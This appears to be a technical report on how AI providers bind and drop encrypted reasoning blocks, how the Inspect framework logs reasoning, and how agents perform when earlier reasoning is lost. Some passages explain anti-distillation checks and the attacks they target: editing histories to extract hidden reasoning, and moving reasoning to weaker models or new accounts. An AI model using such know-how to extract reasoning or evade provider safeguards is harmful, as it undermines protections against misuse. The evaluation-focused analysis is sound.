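A developer can use the `safety_identifier` label to tell OpenAI which end user a request is for. The label must be the same on the request that produced the reasoning and the request that sends it back, or missing from both. A harness will therefore lose the reasoning if it adds the label only when replaying a run, or if it generates a new random label each time it starts. Anthropic's rules have no such condition.

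OpenAI's description of model changes seems to contradict itself. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as examples of models that can reuse one another's reasoning. But under OpenAI's definition of `model_mismatch`, switching to a less capable model in the same family causes earlier reasoning to be dropped. The downgrade rule may not apply to that family, or the example may be out of date. An evaluator can test this by making the switch and checking the reported reason.

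For each of the five reasons, OpenAI says the API removes the item, and it mentions no setting that would reject the request instead. However, at least one kind of model change used to cause an error. In an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a developer posted a 400 error that appeared after a conversation moved to a non-reasoning model. The error message included an instruction to remove the reasoning items and try again.

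### Deleting and editing

OpenAI treats deletion more leniently than Anthropic does. A client can delete whole items from the history without triggering `prefix_mismatch` if it leaves the remaining items unedited. In the taxi example, the evaluator could delete the flight lookup and its result, and block B would still pass OpenAI's prefix check. Under Anthropic's rules, the deletion would invalidate block B, just as the edit did.

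The likely explanation is that someone trying to extract hidden reasoning needs to put new text in front of a block, such as an instruction to print it. Deleting an item adds no text, and it is a common way to make room in a long conversation. An attacker might still benefit from deleting safety instructions, which could be why Anthropic is stricter.

This leniency can mislead evaluators. After the deletion, block B may contain a conclusion drawn from a flight time that is missing from the visible history. Someone reading the shortened log would see the model ask for a 10 AM taxi and might think it guessed. `input_transformations` would not help, because the API dropped nothing.

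### Google's check

Google's documented check for Gemini 3 tests only whether a signature is present, and a dummy value can satisfy it. It is unclear whether Google also compares the signature with the conversation before it.

An error after editing message 3 in a Gemini run would show that Google makes the comparison. Success would be ambiguous, because the server could have passed the reasoning to the model or dropped it without notice.

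### When nothing reports the loss

When a conversation moves to a different model or account, Claude's API lists the dropped blocks only if the client sent the beta header mentioned above. Evaluators therefore have a reason to send it even if they never intend to edit a history. The listed reason is `model_binding_mismatch` for a change of model and `organization_binding_mismatch` for a change of account. A failed prefix check appears as `prefix_binding_mismatch`. The Fable 5.2 guide documents the reporting of account mismatches only for Anthropic's own API and the Google-managed service, so the header may not be enough elsewhere.

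With the header on, Anthropic treats an empty list on every turn as evidence that the history is intact. This check is useful, but it covers only the blocks the client sent, so it misses any that the harness had already lost. If a harness saved only text and tool calls, the API would have nothing to drop and the list would be empty.

Some losses leave only indirect signs. A missing thinking block may mean that a settings conflict turned thinking off, or only that Claude skipped thinking because the request was easy. According to Anthropic, some models also skip thinking when a developer requires a particular tool call. A new thinking block shows that Claude reasoned on this step, but it doesn't show whether Claude had the reasoning from previous steps.

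Anthropic charges for the reasoning blocks it keeps in context but not for those it drops, so an unexpectedly small input token count may also be a sign of missing reasoning. To know what count to expect, an evaluator would need a comparable request in which the blocks were accepted.

### Legitimate edits

Both companies say these rules are meant to prevent distillation. Anthropic describes editing the conversation before a thinking block as a common, publicly documented distillation technique. The limits on models and accounts also prevent a distiller from taking reasoning from an advanced model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards, or moving transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. More broadly, Anthropic is concerned that a model trained on extracted reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its protections against misuse, such as cyberattacks.

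Anthropic acknowledges that people also edit histories for good reasons. The most common is probably *compaction*, in which a program replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. If the program replays only the summary and a new user message, no old thinking block remains to fail the check. If it also keeps the latest turns word for word after the summary, the thinking blocks in those turns can fail because they now follow a different history.

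For most of these uses, Anthropic offers a replacement that leaves the earlier messages unchanged. Its servers can do the compaction or clear old tool results. A developer can change the instructions by adding a system message mid-conversation, and can introduce or remove a tool with a similar addition. A temporary reminder can stay in the stored history while the server stops passing it to the model. Not all of these features are available on every cloud platform, and several are still in beta.

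The replacements can also save money. Providers temporarily store, or cache, text they have already processed, and an edit makes the cache unusable for everything after the edited point. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 for cached input, so an agent that keeps rewriting the start of a long history could pay up to 40 times as much to process the same text again.

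This is a reasonable answer for someone building a product, who mainly needs the agent to keep working, but it is less helpful to an experimenter. In the taxi test, the evaluator could leave message 3 alone and add a new message that moves the flight to 3 PM, but that would test how the model responds to being told about a change. The original test measured whether the model would spot a mistake when, as far as it could tell, the record had always given 3 PM. None of the replacements lets an evaluator edit an earlier message and keep the reasoning that followed it, and any feature that did would also reopen the route that Anthropic is trying to close.

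When a developer removes a password or personal data from a history, Anthropic advises also removing every thinking block after the point where that information first appeared, because the encrypted reasoning may repeat it. An evaluator who cleans a log before sharing it may therefore have to discard most of the reasoning blocks because of a secret that appeared only once, near the beginning.

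## What evaluation logs record and what they leave out

Evaluators often let a general framework handle reasoning blocks. A well-documented example is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Inspect can act as the harness for models from many providers, and it logs every run.

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists faults that developers fixed in how Inspect stores and returns reasoning. Most entries are a single sentence. They show that a fault existed until a certain version, but not how many evaluations it affected. Other frameworks may have had similar faults that their developers published less about.

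### Four records of one step

A single step can leave up to four records, which are easy to confuse:

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it | When it may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised transcript | Messages, tool calls and reasoning blocks, converted to Inspect's own format | Anyone with the log, apart from encrypted parts | If the evaluator turns off detailed logging |
| Raw request and response | The data that Inspect and the API actually exchanged | Anyone with the log, apart from encrypted parts | For most calls, under default settings |
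| Encrypted content | The model's full reasoning | Only the provider | If software lost it or someone removed it before sharing the log |
| Provider's stored conversation | The provider's own copy of the history | The provider, and the customer for the visible parts | If storage was off or the retention period has ended |

The encrypted content is inside both the transcript and the raw record, not in a separate file, so deleting it from one can leave a copy in the other.

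Inspect has turned off OpenAI's storage by default since version 0.3.141 (October 2025), so an evaluator who finds a gap in an OpenAI log normally can't fill it from a stored conversation.

### How Inspect represents reasoning

Inspect converts every provider's reasoning into a content type called `ContentReasoning`, according to UK AISI's *Reasoning*. It detects reasoning from the API's block types, from certain field names, or from tags that some models write around their thoughts. The log viewer displays all of it in the same kind of panel, whether it is an open-weight model's complete reasoning or a summary of Claude's.

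Inspect requests reasoning summaries even when the provider omits them by default. It has requested them from Anthropic since version 0.3.206 (April 2026), so its logs of recent Claude models can contain readable text where a harness that didn't request summaries would have saved empty strings. For OpenAI models, Inspect checks whether the account can receive summaries and runs without them if it can't. Two groups could therefore run the same test and log different amounts of readable text because OpenAI had verified only one of them.

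Labels in older logs can be misleading. Until December 2025, Inspect did not treat Claude's reasoning text as a summary, although UK AISI now says that every Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet returns summaries. Inspect's `redacted` flag also covers more than Anthropic's redacted thinking blocks. It appears to mark any reasoning that Inspect has only in encrypted form, including ordinary OpenAI reasoning, and until May 2026 Inspect also set it on OpenAI reasoning that had readable text. Counting these flags would probably greatly overestimate how much reasoning was withheld on safety grounds.

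### What Inspect sends back

Inspect's `reasoning_history` option controls how much earlier reasoning each new request includes. It can be set to `none`, `all`, `last` or `auto` (the default). UK AISI suggests `last` to keep reasoning from filling the context window. Read literally, `last` would include one reasoning block in the fiftieth request of a run, while `all` would include forty-nine.

UK AISI does not document what `auto` selects for each provider, so a reader can't tell from the setting alone which blocks the model received. The effect of `none` or `last` on Claude during a tool loop is also unclear, because Anthropic requires the client to return every thinking block in the turn. Inspect may override the setting, or the API may reject the request. The raw request would show which blocks Inspect sent.

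The answer can also depend on the version of Inspect. Its handling of Gemini through the OpenRouter gateway changed three times in 2026:

| Version | Date | What Inspect did with Gemini's earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.224 | 20 May | Stopped sending OpenRouter's structured reasoning data, which was causing errors |
| 0.3.250 | 28 July | Sent only readable thoughts, as tagged text |
| 0.3.264 | 16 September | Sent structured data again, including the encrypted thought signature |

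Since September, this route has passed only the signature back to Gemini, without its readable thoughts. An August run and an October run with identical settings could therefore pass different reasoning back to the model. The log lists package versions, so a reader who knows about the change can tell which behaviour applied.

Some faults removed reasoning without causing an error. Until July 2026, Inspect's connection to Amazon Bedrock dropped text and reasoning that came in the same message as a tool call. This could affect nearly every step of an agent evaluation. LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to different providers, replaced a Gemini model's thought signatures with a placeholder if the model's local name did not contain "gemini". Google accepts certain dummy signatures, so a run could continue without its earlier reasoning. UK AISI fixed this on 1 October, within a week of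 adding its dedicated LiteLLM connection.

### Agents with their own software

Evaluators also use Inspect to test complete products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. These programs run their own agent loops. An Inspect component called the agent bridge intercepts their API requests, converts them to Inspect's format, calls the model and converts the response back. A reasoning block has to remain intact through both conversions, and through a third when the agent sends it back.

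In November 2025, Inspect began keeping a separate list of Claude's signatures in case the agent failed to send them back. A June 2026 fix stopped its bridge from losing OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. Since October 2026, the bridge has also refused requests that use `previous_response_id`. This makes the logs more complete, because an agent using that identifier would leave the earlier history on OpenAI's servers and Inspect would see only the new material.

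### Raw requests and responses

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that this is enough to check that the expected data is going out and coming back, without the overhead of storing every call. The `--log-model-api` option saves the raw request and response for every call.

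By default, Inspect saves the raw data for five calls per model, according to its changelog. In an evaluation with 100 tasks of fifty steps each, that would be five calls out of 5,000. Because Inspect normally runs several tasks at once, those five might all be first steps, which have no earlier reasoning to send back. From late February to late April 2026, the default was to save raw data only for errors.

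Saving storage was a good reason for this limit. In stateless mode, the fifty requests in one run contain 1,225 copies of earlier steps. Inspect now stores each repeated message once and refers to it from each event. This and better compression have made typical agent logs about ten times smaller, so saving every call should take less storage than it did.

The raw response matters most when the provider has dropped a block. Inspect's changelog does not mention `input_transformations` in any entry from October 2025 to October 2026. According to the changelog, editing the history has not made Claude Fable 5.1's returned thinking blocks fail on Anthropic's own API since version 0.3.262, but the entry does not explain how. If Inspect has the API drop the mismatched blocks, the evaluation continues with less reasoning and the API lists the dropped blocks in its response. Evaluators who want that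 list should probably save every raw response.

Inspect always keeps the provider's identifier for each response. Except when it sends requests in batches, it also keeps request identifiers for several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. An evaluator can use these identifiers to ask the provider about a particular call. They don't contain the reasoning, and they help only if the provider still has the records and is willing to look.

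### Inputs that changed after the call

A normalised transcript can record the model's input incorrectly. Suppose an agent looks up flight AA100, learns that it departs at noon and books a 10 AM taxi. To save room, the agent then replaces the flight result with "old result removed". In Inspect versions before 0.3.284, which was released on 25 October 2026, this edit could also change the copy of the message already logged for the earlier call. The log would then make it look as if the model chose the taxi without knowing when the flight left.

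The same fault could mislead someone investigating a failed prefix check. The log's copy of the earlier request would already contain the edit, so comparing it with the later request would show no difference. A raw record of the earlier request might show whether the two requests differed, but under the default settings there usually isn't one.

### Settings that did not apply

Inspect offers one scale of reasoning effort for all providers and translates it into whatever each API accepts. The effort in the log's configuration can therefore differ from the effort the provider used. These examples come from UK AISI:

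| Model | Effort set in Inspect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | `none` | The model still reasons, at medium effort by default |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | `none` | The model skips reasoning at the start but writes short progress notes between tool calls |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | `minimal` | Inspect sends `low` |
| GPT-5.5 | `max` | Inspect sends `xhigh` |
| Gemini 4 Argon | `max` | Inspect sends `HIGH` |
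| DeepSeek V4 Pro | `low` | Inspect sends `low`, but DeepSeek's servers use high effort |

In the Sonnet case, the API returns the progress notes as reasoning, so a log can contain `ContentReasoning` even when its effort setting is `none`. GPT-5.6 may use no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at high effort, so an empty step in its log does not by itself show that the harness lost something.

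If the evaluator doesn't set an effort level, the provider's default applies. The default is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.1, so a comparison that leaves effort unset runs the two models at different effort levels.

OpenAI's responses keep reporting the original effort after a `configuration_update` changes it. Since June 2026, Inspect's agent bridge has also, by default, replaced the effort that the tested agent requests with the evaluation's own setting. A coding agent whose configuration file is set to high effort may therefore have run at medium.

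Operators can change settings such as time and token limits while an evaluation is running. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log keeps the launch values and lists later changes separately under `config_updates`. Two functions combine them into the final configuration, but a script that reads only the launch settings would miss the changes. The log also has a `model_fallbacks` field for when another model took over, so the main model named in the log may not apply to every step.

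### Tokens without text

The number of reasoning tokens is often the log's only measure of how much reasoning is hidden. Suppose the taxi-booking step used 940 output tokens, with 890 for reasoning and 50 for the visible tool call. The log might also contain a two-sentence summary of the reasoning, but this is a separate text, not an excerpt from the 890 tokens.

The length of a summary is a poor indicator of the length of the reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, the model answers a question about the capital of France in six words, and the reasoning summary is about 75 words long. On a hard problem, a summary of the same length could cover tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

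OpenAI's pro mode makes the count harder to interpret. It does more model work on each answer, and OpenAI bills for all of it together, so the total may be much larger than the amount of reasoning carried into the next step.

Inspect's own token counts have had errors too. Until July 2026, its output totals for Gemini left out thinking tokens, while its totals for OpenAI and Anthropic models included them. Until August, it misreported reasoning tokens for Claude models that returned empty summaries. In October, UK AISI fixed another undercount, which affected calls that led to several billed requests. A chart of token use across a year of Inspect logs could easily show changes caused by the software.

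### Preparing a log for publication

Suppose a tool prints a password in the fourth step of a fifty-step Claude run. Before publishing the log, the evaluator replaces the password with "[removed]" and, following Anthropic's advice, deletes the 46 thinking blocks that come after it. Someone with a suitable account could still continue the run with its earlier reasoning intact from the end of the fourth step, but not from any later step.

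Deleting the blocks, or replacing the password only in the visible conversation, could leave a readable copy elsewhere in the file. An Inspect log can contain the same text in the message history, the list of events, the attachments, the stored data that events share and the raw API calls. A reasoning summary may also repeat it in different words.

The log's general information also needs checking. Inspect records the address of the code repository used for a run, and some people put an access token in that address. Inspect has removed such tokens only since version 0.3.242, from June 2026, so older logs may contain a working token for the repository.

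It is probably best to keep the original log private and publish a cleaned copy. For many models, outsiders lose little if the copy omits the encrypted content, because the providers' limits on organisations and accounts would stop them from using it. The publisher could replace each encrypted block with a note that it existed, which would preserve the order of events in the run.

Deciding whether to publish reasoning blocks is harder for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which are not on Anthropic's list of models with account-bound blocks. Publishing their blocks may let another group continue the run with the original reasoning, but it may also let someone extract private information that the publisher could not detect. A group that has tested a model on confidential documents should probably leave the blocks out, while one that has used only public puzzles takes less risk by publishing them.

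Inspect keeps a history of edits to scores, tags and metadata, including the author of each edit and an optional reason. UK AISI does not describe a similar history for edits to messages, so the publisher should add a note saying what they removed and where, or a reader could mistake the missing blocks for a fault in the harness. Opening someone else's log is safe by design, but readers should be careful about retrying it, because that runs code named in the log.

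### One step, field by field

This simplified record shows the taxi-booking step as an Inspect log might store it, with full API logging turned on. The values are invented, and the layout differs from the real file.

```
model:               openai/gpt-6.2-astra
packages:            inspect_ai 0.3.287
reasoning_effort:    high
reasoning_history:   auto

input:               the user's message
                     the flight lookup, with block A
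                     the result: delayed, now leaving at 12 PM
output:
  reasoning summary: "The flight leaves at noon, so the taxi
                      should come at 10 AM."
  encrypted content: "gAAAAC..."        // block B
  tool call:         book_taxi, 10 AM

usage:               1,310 input tokens
                     940 output tokens, including 890 for reasoning
response_id:         resp_02
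request_ids:         req_02, HTTP status 200

call:
  request:           everything sent to OpenAI, including block A
  response:          everything received from OpenAI, including
                       reasoning.context: current_turn
                       input_transformations: none listed
```

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| `model` | Which model did the evaluator request? A fallback needs a separate check. |
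| `packages` | Did this version of Inspect have a known fault in how it returned reasoning? |
| `reasoning_effort` | What did the evaluator ask for? The raw request shows how Inspect translated it. |
| `reasoning_history` | Did the evaluator choose to limit earlier reasoning? With `auto`, the answer is in the raw request. |
| `input` | What visible information did the model have when it chose 10 AM? |
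| Reasoning summary | What explanation did the provider supply for the choice? |
| Encrypted content | Is there a block to send back if someone continues the run from here? |
| Tool call | What did the model do, and would it do the same in a rerun? |
| `usage` | How much reasoning took place out of view? |
| `response_id` and `request_ids` | Which call should the evaluator ask OpenAI about? |
| `call.request` | Did the harness send block A back, unchanged and in the right place? |
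| `reasoning.context` | Could the model use reasoning from earlier turns? |
| `input_transformations` | Did OpenAI report dropping block A? |

With its default settings, Inspect would omit the `call` section from most steps. The log would still contain block A in the earlier message, but a reader would have to assume that Inspect sent the block back and that OpenAI gave it to the model.

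## What happens to an agent when its earlier reasoning is lost

An agent that loses its earlier reasoning still has its tool calls and their results, and can sometimes work out the lost reasoning again. Companies and researchers have measured how much the loss hurts performance by running the same model on the same tasks with and without its earlier reasoning. Two incidents in early 2026, in which software accidentally lost or misdirected reasoning blocks, also show the effects.

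Experiments are easiest with open-weight models, because the experimenter writes the whole prompt and can delete any part of the reasoning. With a closed model, the experimenter can only withhold blocks of reasoning or change a setting, and only where the provider allows it.

### Comparisons by model developers

*Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, through OpenAI's Responses API than through its Chat Completions API, which discards reasoning between calls. Coffey and Mital, who work at OpenAI, attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning. They don't give the number of tasks or the two scores, and without the scores it is unclear whether 5% means five percentage points.

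A week after releasing its open-weight model M2, MiniMax (2025) published a fuller comparison. It had noticed that many applications did not pass M2's reasoning back to the model, often because the Chat Completions format had no place for it. MiniMax tested M2 on five benchmarks with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two harnesses for a closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of moves with brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old history. With OpenAI's harness, the model's score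 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It later tried both approaches on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets it keep notes, and 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with a harness that preserves reasoning and uses compaction (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

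| Model and test | Without earlier reasoning | With it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TAUBench | Not given | 5% better | Coffey and Mital |
| M2, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.2 | 69.4 | MiniMax |
| M2, Tau² (customer service) | 64 | 87 | MiniMax |
| M2, BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.4 | 44.0 | MiniMax |
| M2, GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 | MiniMax |
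| M2, xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | MiniMax |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3%, with compaction | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9%, with compaction | ARC Prize |

The ARC-AGI-3 results are impressive, but they can't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning, because both harnesses also changed how old history was treated. The scoring may also enlarge the effect because it compares a model's action count with a human's. A model that has to rediscover the rules therefore loses points even if it eventually wins.

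M2's results depend heavily on the task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the 2.2-point difference is 11 tasks, which could easily be variation between runs. The 23-point difference on Tau² is much harder to explain that way. MiniMax gives no sample sizes or repeated runs for any of the five results.

OpenAI and MiniMax both published these figures to persuade developers to return reasoning, so they would have had little reason to publicise a benchmark where returning it made no difference.

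### Deleting reasoning from eight open models

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, found that the same deletion ruined some models' performance and hardly affected others'. They used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in which a user makes requests over two to eight turns and the model fulfils them by calling tools. Five models attempted all 794 tasks and three attempted 200, with three runs per condition.

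The deletion condition removed the reasoning from every earlier turn but kept the tool calls, their results, and all reasoning from the current turn. This is close to OpenAI's `current_turn` setting, but it doesn't show what happens if a model loses its reasoning partway through a long turn.

| Model | Tasks | Success with earlier reasoning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 200 | 51.8% | 0.5% |
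| GLM-Z1-9B | 200 | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 794 | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 200 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 794 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 794 | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 794 | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 794 | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Model size does not explain the differences, since one of the three 32-billion-parameter models had the worst collapse and the other two barely changed. Deleting more of the earlier reasoning made no clear difference to Qwen3-32B. On a 200-task subset, it succeeded 56.5% of the time with all its earlier reasoning and 55.0% with none, and its scores with part of the reasoning deleted showed no trend.

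A model's final score can hide a large change in how it worked. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed six tool calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, and succeeded both times. Baichuan-M2-32B tended to give up. On a task it had completed in four calls, it made one call and stopped. R1-Distill-14B's behavior changed most when Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns. The share of sessions in which it repeated an identical call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%, and in one session it listed the same directory 418 times.

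Small samples can mislead. In an earlier test on 40 tasks, GLM-Z1-32B seemed to lose ten points without its reasoning, but on the full set the loss was 1.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3–5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues found that keeping it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by half a point. The two groups may have formatted the conversations or run the tools differently. Whatever the cause, an effect of a few points is probably not a stable property of the model.

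Training may explain some of the larger differences. Qwen3's standard conversation format removes old reasoning, so Qwen3 models may already be adapted to working without it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with reasoning carried from turn to turn, so removing it makes the conditions less like those in training. Li and colleagues also suspect that training history matters, but their experiment did not vary it.

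### Conclusions that exist only in the reasoning

The effect of losing earlier reasoning depends on the task as well as the model. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran agents to a chosen point and then continued from there twice, once with the earlier reasoning in the prompt and once without it. The tasks came from HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simple science experiments in a text-based simulation.

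On HotpotQA, all four models tested gave fewer fully correct answers without their earlier reasoning, with losses of 9 to 23 percentage points. The worst-affected model got 20 fewer right out of 88. On ScienceWorld, four Qwen3 models showed no clear change in success over 400 paired runs. Qwen3-8B was in both experiments, so losing earlier reasoning can hurt a model's performance on one kind of task without clearly changing it on another.

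*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) offers a plausible explanation, which is that old reasoning matters while it is the only record of a conclusion. Once the agent has written the conclusion into a file, or a tool result shows the same thing, the reasoning becomes replaceable.

In one experiment, an agent was restarted from fixed points with different parts of its history removed. With its full reasoning, the agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules for the task. Keeping only the most recent reasoning gave the same score. Deleting only the most recent reasoning reduced the score to 0.760, and deleting all the reasoning reduced it to 0.675. Clearing the reasoning made no difference in a case where the agent had already saved the relevant code to disk. Hiding an error message that the agent had already seen made it run another command and get the same error again.

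This explanation fits M2's scores fairly well. When an agent fixes a bug, much of its progress is in the edited files, and keeping earlier reasoning improved M2's score on SWE-bench Verified only a little. When an agent searches the web, it may have a long list of pages and no visible record of which ones it has ruled out, and keeping earlier reasoning raised M2's score on BrowseComp by 12.6 points.

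An agent can also make up for lost reasoning by thinking again. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had models move files while avoiding locked ones. A background process kept locking and unlocking files and announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked. The model could always work this out from the visible history.

When Qwen3-8B did not reason at all, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each action but lost that reasoning afterwards, the rate was about 2%, and keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only half a percentage point. Each condition had 500 episodes of up to eight turns. In episodes of up to sixteen turns, however, keeping the reasoning reduced the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Earlier reasoning therefore seems to help more when there is more history to reconstruct, so results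 from short tasks may not apply to a fifty-step evaluation.

### When losing reasoning helps

Some agents did better without their earlier reasoning. In the ScienceWorld experiment by Wisznia and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without it and 3 with it. The researchers built the conversation format for this model themselves, so the result may partly reflect that format.

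Wang and colleagues also deleted all of DeepSeek V4 Flash's earlier reasoning on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and it used 63% fewer tokens. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the security tasks, and the coding score barely changed.

This result is hard to interpret, because removing a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the score by 5.3 points and cut tokens by more than half. Such a small part of the reasoning seems unlikely to have done so much harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small change can lead an agent to make different tool calls and stop at a different point. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

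*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found slightly negative results from keeping earlier reasoning in conversations. In a comparison using 2,613 additional conversations, Qwen3.8-Flash averaged lower scores in social interaction, emotional support and persuading people to donate when it kept its earlier reasoning, but did a little better at bargaining.

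Old reasoning can do harm when it is out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi tested cases in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a background process then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without thinking again, it tried to move the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old reasoning in the prompt, and in 10 without it. When it had the old reasoning but thought again before acting, it tried in 21. An evaluator who changes a tool result but keeps the reasoning that followed it creates a similar conflict between the two.

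Anthropic's documentation states more firmly that preserving thinking blocks has no negative effect on model performance. The experiments above show that this isn't true of every model, but they don't contradict the documentation because none of them tested Claude.

### Tokens and cost

Removing text from a prompt does not always make a run cheaper, because it breaks the provider's cache and may leave the model with work to repeat. Wisznia and colleagues write the total change in cost as

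ΔC = ΔM + ΔB

where ΔM is the change if the agent writes exactly the same tokens, and ΔB is the change that comes from the agent behaving differently. They calculate ΔM by repricing a recorded run, but measuring ΔB requires a new run.

In one worked example, an agent has a cached history of 16,000 tokens, produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning and makes a 100-token tool call. The next request adds 500 tokens of input, and the model generates 100 more. If the server has cached the model's output, it processes only the 600 new tokens when the reasoning is kept. It processes 700 when the reasoning is deleted, because the tool call now follows different text and must be processed again. If the server caches only the input, it processes 2,700 tokens with the reasoning kept and still 700 with it deleted.

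The same reversal appeared in the Qwen3-8B runs on ScienceWorld. Dropping earlier reasoning took an estimated 1.74 times as much computation as keeping it when the server reused the model's output, but only 0.34 times as much when the server reused nothing. These ratios don't measure the price a customer would pay.

Keeping only recent reasoning can cost much more than keeping all of it or none of it. In 132 recorded runs, a policy that kept the latest five reasoning blocks shortened the prompts by just 1.6% but cost about four times as much as keeping everything, assuming the server could reuse the model's output. Each time the policy dropped an older block, it changed the history and invalidated the cache. Immediately deleting every block cost about the same as keeping them all.

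OpenAI's figures support retaining reasoning. According to Coffey and Mital, its internal tests showed 40–80% better cache use with the Responses API than with Chat Completions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that a model without its reasoning items may give worse answers and use more tokens to repeat earlier work, but gives no figures for GPT-6.2.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly removed earlier reasoning from users' conversations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, including the one that caused this fault.

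Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls remain available to the model. On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions resumed after more than an hour. The cached copy of the conversation would have expired by then, making the next request slow and expensive. Anthropic intended Claude Code to clear the old reasoning once, to shrink that request, and then resume sending the full reasoning history.

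Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. It set each request to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, this counted as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning from the work in progress. Claude continued working, but with less and less information about why it had chosen its current approach.

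Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the constant removal of thinking blocks caused this by preventing its servers from using the cache. Wisznia and colleagues found the same caching problem with a moving window of recent reasoning.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification, and Anthropic's staff did not catch it when using the product themselves. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which most tests would not reproduce. Two unrelated changes also made it harder to find. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other was a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public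 version.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101. Afterwards, it ran its automated reviewer on the original code changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. Anthropic said it would give the reviewer access to more repositories and have more staff use the public version. On 23 April, it reset usage limits for all subscribers.

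The complaints can't show how much damage the missing reasoning did, because Anthropic made other changes at around the same time:

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old thinking cleared on every turn after an idle period | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
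| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

For about three days, from 7 to 10 April, the clearing bug was the only one of the three in effect. Anthropic measured a 3% drop on one evaluation caused by the instruction to write less, but published no such figure for the lost reasoning.

The API was working as documented, but Claude Code's requests used the setting `clear_thinking_20251015`, which made it discard the reasoning. An ordinary transcript might not have revealed the fault, because its messages could have looked complete. A raw record of each request would have shown the setting.

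### LiteLLM in February 2026

LiteLLM, which forwards requests to different providers, had a more visible failure. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the failure occurred when customers used LiteLLM to spread requests across several accounts, for example to get more capacity from OpenAI models in different regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

LiteLLM treated the accounts as interchangeable, so it could send an agent's first request to an account in the eastern United States and the next to one in western Europe. The first account returned an encrypted reasoning item. The second belonged to a different organisation and could not decrypt that item, so the API rejected the request with the error `invalid_encrypted_content`.

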